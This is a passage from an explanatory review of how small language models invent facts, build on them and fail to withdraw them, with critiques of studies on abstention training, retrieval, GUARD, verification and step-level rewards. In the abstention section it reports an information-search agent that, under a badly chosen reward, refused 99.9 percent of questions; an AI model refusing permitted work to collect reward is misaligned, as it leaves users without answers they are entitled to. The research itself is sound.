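A model can correct a false equation by redoing the sum, but it can't recompute an invented fact. Many of the false results in the experiment were also implausible, such as 40 − 7 = 89, whereas a model's own inventions are claims to which it assigned a fairly high probability. Both differences suggest that small models would adopt invented facts more often than false sums, although the experiment didn't test this.

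### Right answers with flawed steps

Counting only wrong answers misses cases where a model reaches the right answer through false steps. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) looked for such cases in 10,734 chains of thought by Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The questions came from GSM8K (school math), ARC (school science) and HotpotQA (questions that require facts from more than one document). The table shows the share of correct answers that had flawed reasoning.

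| Model | School science | School math | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 44% | 61% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47% | 59% | 59% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 63% | 84% | 69% |

In the paper's opening example, a model has to work out 15 percent of 80. It writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2 and that the result is 12. The answer is right, but the multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16. Either the two errors canceled out by chance or the written steps did not determine the answer.

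The figure of 50 to 69 percent depends heavily on how Advani defined flawed reasoning. Judge models scored each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong, and a chain counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. Longer chains could therefore contain more errors without counting as flawed. A ten-step chain with two wrong steps and eight correct ones averages 0.8 and passes, while a two-step chain with one correct step and one partly flawed step averages 0.75 and does not.

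Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flawed chains and avoiding false alarms. Advani reports the share of flawed chains only for 0.8, so it isn't clear how much a slightly different threshold would change that share. Calling these chains fundamentally flawed, as Advani does, is also too strong, since some contain only a minor slip.

The paper describes its judges in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored each step on the three-point scale. According to the supplement, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered yes or no to whether the supplied context fully supported the step. The small models always picked their most probable token according to the main text, but sampled at random according to the supplement. The judges agreed fairly well, with a score of 0.657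 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but this doesn't show that their judgments were correct.

The yes-or-no question would have counted some good steps as flawed. For HotpotQA, the context was a set of sentences that supported the right answer, which the small models did not see without retrieval. If a model recalled a true fact that was not in those sentences, a judge that followed its instructions would reject the step. This could explain part of the high rate on that dataset. For the math problems, the context was a correct breakdown of the solution, so a judge might also reject a valid alternative method.

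Of 1,000 flawed steps examined, 25 percent contained fabricated information, 60 percent were calculation errors and 14 percent were invalid inferences. The calculation category also included the misuse of facts, so it isn't clearly separate from fabrication. These percentages are shares of flawed steps, so they don't show how many of the models' answers contained fabricated information.

These results mean that an estimate based only on wrong answers will miss invented facts that did no harm, while one based on every flawed chain of reasoning will include many answers that did not depend on the flaw.

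### What retrieval and self-critique changed

Advani also tested whether retrieval, which places relevant documents in the model's input, improves the chains. Advani reports the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Retrieval had almost no effect on school science, but d was between 0.23 and 0.43 on school math and between 0.51 and 0.93 on HotpotQA. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.93 would mean the average chain with retrieval scored higher than about 82 percent of chains without it.

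On HotpotQA, the models received exactly the sentences they needed, and on the other two datasets they received a correct breakdown of the solution, so the experiment involved no search. Advani describes the results as an upper limit on what retrieval can do. The results may also be inflated if the judges checked each step against the same text the models had received, because a model could then raise its score by repeating that text.

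With retrieval, the share of flawed steps that contained fabricated information rose from 25.2 to 29.7 percent. Advani interprets this as a trade-off in which calculation errors fall and fabrication rises. But the number of steps with fabrications may have fallen if retrieval reduced the total number of flawed steps. For example, if the total fell from 1,000 to 800, the number with fabrications would fall from 252 to about 238. That number rises only if retrieval reduces the total by less than about 15 percent.

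Prompting the models to review their own reasoning made their reasoning chains slightly worse on average (effect size d = −0.14). In the conditions where the harm was greatest, d was −0.33, which would put the average chain with review below about 63 percent of those without it. Prompting the models to verify each step before starting the next had a similar average effect, and the two prompts together lowered scores in 78 percent of conditions.

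Advani's explanation is that small models write text that resembles a review without checking anything, and invent new justifications along the way. The evidence is indirect and consists mostly of small changes in the types of error. The explanation fits earlier findings that a model can't usefully check a fact it never learned. But the effects are small, and the scoring may count the review as extra steps, which would give the model more chances to lose points.

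### Where small models first go wrong

*PhysElite* (2026) tested models on physics problems at international olympiad level and recorded the first step in each derivation that did not earn full marks. On average, the first error came at step 2.48 for Claude Opus 4.6 and at around step 1.4 for the weaker open models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed at the first step in 96.8 percent of cases.

If every step had the same chance of failing, an average first error at step 2.48 would correspond to a failure rate of about 40 percent per step, and one at step 1.4 to about 71 percent. The 7-billion-parameter model seldom gets even the first step right, so these results hardly show it building on a false step. The problems are far harder than what people usually ask a small model, and they include images, so some first errors may come from misreading a diagram.

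Advani found that flawed steps came slightly late in the chain, at an average position of 0.56 to 0.71, where 0 is the beginning and 1 is the end. This does not contradict *PhysElite*. Advani averaged the positions of all flawed steps, so a chain whose first error comes early and leads to several others would also have a late average.

In *Where Larger Models Excel*, Lin and Huang (2026) looked at the type of the first error instead of its position. They compared Qwen3 8B with Qwen3 32B, and GPT-OSS-20B with GPT-OSS-120B, on questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers kept only the questions that the larger model solved at least six more times than the smaller one.

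Gemini 3 Pro then identified the stage where the smaller model first failed. The possible stages were reading the question, understanding it, turning it into a mathematical or logical operation, carrying out the operation, and expressing the answer. Most first errors occurred when the smaller models set up the operation or carried it out.

To see whether a model failed at the same stage each time, Lin and Huang calculated

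**dispersion = H / Hₘₐₓ**

where H is the entropy of the stages at which the model failed and Hₘₐₓ is the highest entropy possible with that number of failures. If a model fails ten times at the same stage, the dispersion is 0. If it fails twice at each of the five stages, the dispersion is 1, and if it fails nine times at one stage and once at another, the dispersion is about 0.2. The averages for the two smaller models were between 0.05 and 0.27 across the four subjects, so their failures were quite consistent.

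Lin and Huang conclude that the failures reflect structural weaknesses rather than random hallucination. Consistent failures can't establish this, because a model can also hallucinate consistently, as DeepSeek-R1 did when Lu and colleagues asked it about internet protocols. The list of stages also has no category for falsely recalled facts, so Gemini 3 Pro would have had to assign any invented constant or formula to one of the listed stages.

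The questions are also unusual, since only 115 of 2,919 (about 4 percent) showed a large enough gap between the two models for Qwen3. On such questions, a small model's false premise often comes from setting up the problem badly. The study can't show how often the false premise comes from an invented fact, because few of the questions tested factual recall.

### Following a claim to the final answer

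Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured all the parts of the process within the same conversations in *MedBench v5*, but only in large models. They turned 90 medical cases into multi-turn conversations, with eight versions of each case. One version was unchanged, and the other seven covered every combination of three changes: withholding evidence such as laboratory results, inserting a contradictory statement, and providing the evidence late. This produced 720 conversations.

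A judge model marked each claim that had no support in the information available at that turn. The benchmark then tracked these claims through the conversation.

| Measure | What it counts | Related part of the process |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Unsupported numbers or facts that the model states | Invention |
| Propagation | Unsupported claims that persist in later turns or serve as premises there | Adoption and failure to withdraw |
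| Anchoring | Unsupported claims that become part of the evidence for the final diagnosis | The answer rests on the invention |
| Interaction with contradictions | Whether a contradiction makes the model drop a claim or invent an explanation | Withdrawal |

Withholding or delaying evidence had little effect on how often the models made unsupported claims, but it led them to keep more of these claims in later turns and reuse more of them in their reasoning. Combining missing and late evidence did the most damage. An explicit contradiction sometimes made a model more careful but did not reliably stop a false claim from spreading.

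The final answer could look sound even when the process behind it had got worse. In the cases that included images, GPT-5.5 detected every contradiction in the unchanged conversations but only 29 percent when evidence was both missing and late. The share of unsupported evidence in its conclusions changed much less, rising from 4 to 11 percent. These figures come from only 15 original cases.

Ding and colleagues argue that models keep false claims mainly because they fail to notice contradictions and revise their diagnoses. This is plausible, but the evidence is that both problems worsened under the same conditions, and missing information could have caused each separately. The automatic scoring may also be unreliable. On 440 answers from the benchmark's other tests, its agreement with human ratings was 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers report no such comparison for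 the measures in the table.

The models in this part of the study were among the strongest available, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max. DeepSeek-R1 is also a large model, and it adopted about half of its own false claims in the chains that Lu and colleagues traced to wrong answers. The same methods would work on small models, but the rates may not be similar, because small models continued from a false equation much more often than large ones in *Fragile Thoughts*.

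### Why the figures can't simply be multiplied

It is tempting to take one figure for each factor and multiply them. Suppose a small model invents an answer to half of the questions about obscure botanists. The 73 percent of right answers that Ministral 3B lost to a false equation could serve as the adoption rate. For the last factor, one could use the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that Qwen2.5 7B failed to reject about half of its wrong trivia answers when asked to check them. The result would be

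**0.5 × 0.73 × 0.5 ≈ 0.18**

or about 18 percent. The calculation combines an assumption, a 3-billion-parameter model doing arithmetic and a 7-billion-parameter model answering trivia, so it describes no actual model.

The estimate also counts withdrawal twice. In *Fragile Thoughts*, a model that used the false number and later corrected it could still reach the right answer, so the 73 percent already covers both adopting the number and failing to withdraw it. Removing the last factor doubles the estimate to about 37 percent.

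Even accurate figures for one model could give the wrong product, because a model tends to invent the facts that it is least able to check. Suppose half of the questions are about well-known botanists and half about obscure ones, with these made-up rates:

| | Well-known | Obscure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a university | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Uses it as a premise | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Does not withdraw it | 30% | 95% | 62.5% |
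| Answer rests on the invention | 2.4% | 68.4% | 35.4% |

Multiplying the averages of the first three rates gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.625, or 25 percent. The true figure is 35 percent, because most of the inventions are about obscure botanists, and the model almost never withdraws those. An experimenter who plants the same number of errors in easy and hard questions would overestimate how often the model withdraws its own inventions.

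A direct measurement would avoid these problems by following the same claims throughout. Researchers could take 1,000 botanists, some real and some nonexistent like Merrow, and ask a small model when the university each one attended was founded. They would count the replies that named a university without any basis, replace that name with another to see whether the year changed, and count how often the model finished without taking the claim back. All three probabilities would come from one model and one set of inventions, and their product would be the share of answers that rest on an invented fact.

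## What interrupts the process

Researchers have tried to interrupt the process before the model states a fact, while it is writing, after it has made a claim, and in advance through training. Acting early has an advantage, because a model that never writes "Uppsala" can't reason from it. But most remedies also remove some right answers, and in small models the loss can be large.

### Declining to answer

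Giving a model permission to decline a question does little on its own. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) put short factual questions to Qwen3 8B and allowed it to decline, but it rarely did, even on questions it got wrong. After further training with a reward that favored admitting uncertainty over giving a wrong answer, the model declined 55.2 percent of the questions in PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, and 27.5 percent of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell by less than 15 percent in relative terms, so a model that had answered 20 questions in 100 correctly would still answer at least 17 correctly.

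Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, looked more closely at which questions a model learns to decline. One of the methods they tested, TruthRL, gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The models had to answer from memory.

| Model after TruthRL | PopQA: answered | PopQA: wrong, out of those answered | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong, out of those answered |
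|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 29% | 73% | 16% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20% | 31% | 78% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 28% | 90% | 11% |

Before training, the models had answered 84 percent of the declined questions incorrectly and 16 percent correctly, on average across these two question sets and a third. Since they declined about 44 of every 100 questions, they gave up roughly 7 correct answers per 100 questions.

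The 84 percent should be compared with a baseline, because the models got more than half of all the questions wrong. Declining at random would have scored about 55 percent, by a rough calculation from the published averages. Declining the answers whose tokens had the lowest average probability scored 59 percent. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers to a question and measures how much they differ in meaning, scored 85 percent without any training.

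Zhang and colleagues conclude that abstention training helps mainly by making answers more accurate. They therefore trained models only for accuracy and used a small classifier that reads the model's internal states to determine when to decline. When both systems answered the same number of questions, 26.0 percent of their system's answers were wrong, compared with 26.9 percent of TruthRL's. The classifier's threshold is adjustable, so a medical app could decline more questions than a quiz game using the same model.

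It is less clear how much developers can change how often a model declines to answer by adjusting the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. But Zhang and colleagues tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine cases.

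A badly chosen reward can also teach a model to refuse almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trained agents that search for information, a reward of 0.05 for refusing led one agent to refuse 99.9 percent of the time. This makes sense if wrong answers earned nothing, because an agent that succeeds less than 5 percent of the time early in training then earns more by always refusing.

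Unlike most of these questions, the Merrow question has no right answer. A good reply would be that the model has no record of a botanist named Ada Merrow. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. They report that it did about as well on these questions as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1. However, success on one kind of unanswerable question doesn't guarantee success on another. In *TIAR* (2026), several versions of Llama 3.1 8B declined about 46 to 100 percent of the questions they should have declined, depending on the test.

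### Looking the fact up

Retrieval lets a model copy a fact from a document instead of recalling it. Advani found that nearly ideal documents improved small models' reasoning on questions that needed several facts, but an ordinary search often returns the wrong documents.

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested both situations. Pandey first asked each model the questions without documents to find out which answers it already knew. The model then got passages from an ordinary search or, in the "oracle" condition, a passage certain to contain the answer. The table covers 756 questions.

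| Model | Unknown answers gained, ordinary search | Unknown answers gained, oracle | Known answers lost, ordinary search | Known answers lost, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5% | 10% | 64% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6% | 13% | 54% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 15% | 51% | 42% |

The 7-billion-parameter model answered 18.5 percent of the questions correctly without retrieval. With ordinary search, it got 8.0 percent of the remaining questions right, a gain of 6.5 points, but missed 51.2 percent of those it had previously answered correctly, a loss of 9.5 points. Its overall score therefore fell by about 3 points. The oracle passages raised its score by 4 points. Pandey concludes that small models fail mainly at using documents, and that better search would help them little.

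The oracle passages are too weak to support that conclusion. They came from a sample of about 2 percent of English Wikipedia, and a passage qualified if it contained the text of the answer. A sample that small should rarely include the article a question is about, yet Pandey found a matching passage for 76 percent of the questions. Many of the matches were probably coincidences. If the question is which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, any passage that mentions Denmark would count. Refusals made up 24 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures, and some of them may have been correct responses to passages that didn't support the answer.

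The scoring was also strict, counting "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" as wrong because the expected answer was the single word "Canberra". More lenient scoring would raise the 15 percent in the table to about 21 percent. If documents make a model's answers longer, some of the known answers counted as lost may have been right.

Small models do much better with documents that address the question. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 0.6B texts containing the necessary evidence for questions from the same two collections that Pandey used. Its answers scored 61 and 63 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct ones. The measure is more lenient than Pandey's and the model is newer, but the gap between the results is too wide to be consistent with small models being generally unable to use documents.

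No document could state Merrow's university. A search program that returns the closest matches might return pages about other botanists, including one who did attend Uppsala. The model would have to detect that none of the pages mentions her, and an instruction to answer from the documents may lead it to give another botanist's university as hers.

### Stepping in while the model writes

GUARD, the method that Zhu and colleagues built on their study of failed reasoning, tries to catch an error as it begins. It needs no training and no outside source. It works as follows:

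1. Whenever the model starts a new block of text, usually after a blank line, GUARD computes the entropy of the next-token distribution. It steps in if this is higher than 90 percent of the values so far in the same chain. The threshold therefore adapts to a model or a problem that produces high entropy throughout.
2. From that point, the model writes three continuations of up to 200 tokens. One continues normally, one begins with "Wait," and one begins with "Let me reconsider:".
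3. GUARD averages the entropy over each continuation, keeps the one with the lowest average, and discards the other two.
4. Once the model has used 80 percent of its token limit, GUARD stops branching. If the model is then about to write "Wait", GUARD ends the reasoning and makes it answer.

The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and programming, with a limit of 10,000 tokens.

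| Model | Without GUARD | With GUARD | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36.2% | 45.0% | 6,600 → 7,300 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3% | 59.8% | 6,000 → 6,700 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 61.8% | 71.3% | 6,600 → 7,500 tokens |

The gains are similar at all three sizes. GUARD also raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, from 19.6 to 26.7 percent on five mathematics tests.

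Much of the improvement may come from the last step, late stopping. When the researchers turned it off, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.0 percent, only 1.7 points above its score without GUARD. A model that reaches the token limit without answering gets no credit, so forcing it to finish can help even if branching corrected nothing. Branching also helps when late stopping is on, since removing any one of the three continuations lowered the score by 2.7 to 5.5 points.

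None of the tests was mainly about recalling obscure facts, and choosing the continuation with the lowest average entropy is questionable for that task. In mathematics, Zhu and colleagues found that entropy jumped where an error began and was higher on average in invalid segments. For invented facts, the jump that Chakrabarti measured fades almost at once, so it would barely change an average over 200 tokens. If the entropy is 3.5 at "Uppsala" and 0.3 at every other token, the average is 0.316, and a more honest continuation whose less predictable wording averages 0.4 would be rejected.

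Low entropy shows that the wording is predictable, which is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. Zhang and colleagues obtained 59 percent from average token probability, a closely related measure, which supports this. A model can also be consistently wrong, and then even the first word of the false claim has low entropy.

GUARD would probably miss the Merrow invention. It checks only the beginning of a block, and "Uppsala" comes in the middle of a sentence. If the block did trigger it, the continuation beginning with "Wait," might lead to an admission that the model has no record of her. GUARD would keep that admission only if its average entropy was lower than that of the fluent sentences about Uppsala.

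### Checking without the draft

A model that checks a claim with its own draft in view is likely to repeat it. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a method for avoiding this. The model writes a draft, plans questions that would test the facts in it, answers those questions, and then writes a final version. The simplest variant, which does all of this in one continuous text, reduced hallucinations, but the model still tended to repeat those in the draft. In the "factored" variants, the model answers the questions without seeing the draft. Hiding the whole draft goes further than showing the model only its most recent steps, since a recent step may be the false one.

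Checking a claim in a separate context removes the influence of the draft but doesn't change the model's parameters, so it works better on random inventions than on learned misconceptions. Suppose a model answers "Uppsala" 6 percent of the time when asked where Merrow studied. A separate check would repeat that invention only 6 percent of the time, and several checks would probably produce different universities. But if the model has learned a misconception that it repeats 90 percent of the time, each check will repeat it just as often.

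Semantic entropy provides the best evidence for small models because the model samples each answer from the question alone. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it identified wrong answers from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters about as well as abstention training did. These tests cover only part of the full procedure, since the models did not have to plan their own questions or revise a draft. The method also requires several answers to check one, which is a drawback on a phone.

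Small models can also check claims against a supplied document, and *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (2025) found them a workable choice for this when computing power is limited. They are less reliable without a document, although Kletz and colleagues got promising results by combining small models' judgments in a vote.

"Where did Ada Merrow study?" is a better check on the invented claim that she studied at Uppsala than "Did Ada Merrow study at Uppsala?", which puts the invention back into the context and invites a "yes". If the answer is "Lund", the model should treat the disagreement as a reason to withdraw the claim. If it simply replaces "Uppsala" with "Lund", the final version relies on a new invention.

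### Using the guess as a search query

Sengupta and Wang (2026), in *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?*, propose nearly the opposite. They let a small model guess, use the guess to search for evidence, and show the model its guess again when it gives the final answer. They argue that a wrong guess is often close to the truth. In their example, a model is asked which league Luka Modrić plays in. It answers "La Liga", the Spanish league, and explains that he plays for AC Milan and that AC Milan competes in La Liga. The claim about AC Milan's league is false, but a search for the club leads to the correct one, Serie A.

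The model first answers without reasoning. It then explains the answer as a list of short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Modrić | plays for | AC Milan". Each statement becomes a search query that returns five passages. The model then reads the question, its first answer, the statements and the passages, and gives a final answer.

Sengupta and Wang tested this with Qwen2.5 7B on 500 questions from each of three datasets whose questions each require several facts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly.

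| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess only | 14.1% |
| One ordinary search, using the question | 17.3% |
| Guess, then search, with the guess hidden at the end | 14.4% |
| Guess, then search, with the guess shown at the end | 20.2% |

Four of the five methods that alternated between planning and searching scored between 8 and 12 percent. A 7-billion-parameter model may do better with a simple procedure, since it can make a mistake at every extra step.

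The search corrected 163 wrong guesses but spoiled 71 of the 211 right ones. The model thus lost a third of its right guesses, compared with about half in Pandey's test of the same model with ordinary search. To protect right guesses, the researchers let the model skip the search when the average probability of its answer tokens was high enough. This saved work but lowered accuracy to 18.6 percent, perhaps because token probability is a weak sign of truth.

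Hiding the guess made the results worse, which seems to contradict the argument for checking without the draft. New documents in the context may explain the difference, because the model can compare the guess with them and fall back on the guess if they are inconclusive.

That fallback is harmful when the guess has no basis. In one failure Sengupta and Wang describe, the model could not recall which 1940 film an actor had appeared in. It wrote placeholders into its statements, retrieved the wrong passages and linked the actor to the wrong film. For Merrow, the queries would be "Ada Merrow | studied at | Uppsala University" and "Uppsala University | founded in | 1477". The first would find nothing about her, but the second would find solid evidence for the date. The model could then return 1477 along with real documents, making the answer look even better supported than before.

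### Rewarding each step

Fine-tuning on text that contains corrections can teach a small model to reconsider, but it doesn't directly penalize a false step. Li and Ng developed a training method that does, called FSPO. It splits a chain of thought into sentences, and a checking program compares each one with evidence from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if the evidence does neither. The total reward is

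**reward = answer score + average sentence score**

where the answer score is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. A chain with a right answer, two supported sentences, one neutral sentence and one contradicted sentence would earn 1 + (1 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4, or 1.25.

FSPO also adjusts the training signal for individual sentences. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes all the text in a model's better attempts more likely and all the text in the worse ones less likely. FSPO reverses this for supported sentences in the worse attempts and for contradicted sentences in the better ones, so training discourages a false step even when the answer that follows is right.

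Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 factual questions with evidence and 8,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the share of truthful or correct answers before and after training.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | School math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 38% → 58% | 48% → 83% | 40% → 52% | 65% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 37% → 54% | 38% → 65% | 32% → 50% | 73% → 89% |
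| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 26% → 41% | 37% → 67% | 12% → 42% | 78% → 86% |

These gains also include the effect of ordinary training on right answers. But for the base Qwen model, FSPO did better on both HaluEval and a mathematics test than training with the answer score alone, so the sentence scores also helped.

The benefit may be smaller in smaller models. Nie and colleagues retested FSPO on models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and compared it with their own method. They gave the models a source text with each question and used a larger model to judge whether the text supported the answer.

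| Model | Before training | Answer score only | FSPO | Method of Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 77.3% | 69.5% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 81.3% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 90.1% | 81.8% | 90.2% | 91.5% |

FSPO barely changed the two Qwen3 models. Rewarding only the answer made the larger one clearly worse. It improved the distilled model's answers but made its chains of thought less faithful to the text.

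Nie and colleagues score a sentence −1 whenever the checking program doesn't find it faithful to the text. They also cut a chain at its first unfaithful sentence and let the model continue from the part before it, so that training can compare the two continuations. On questions about news articles, this reduced the share of unfaithful sentences in the distilled model's chains from 21 to 8 percent when the answer was right, and from 41 to 14 percent when it was wrong. The model could earn rewards by repeating true but useless statements, so the researchers also penalized repetition. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise penalizes unsupported steps while preserving the valid parts of a derivation, and reports fewer hallucinations across several models.

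Staying faithful to a supplied text is easier than knowing when memory is unreliable, so these results may not carry over to questions without documents. If the evidence doesn't mention Merrow, FSPO would give "She studied at Uppsala University" a score of 0, the same as "Hmm". The stricter rule could give that sentence −1. But Nie and colleagues apply their sentence scores only when the final answer is right, and a question about Merrow's university has no right answer unless the training counts "I don't know" as one.
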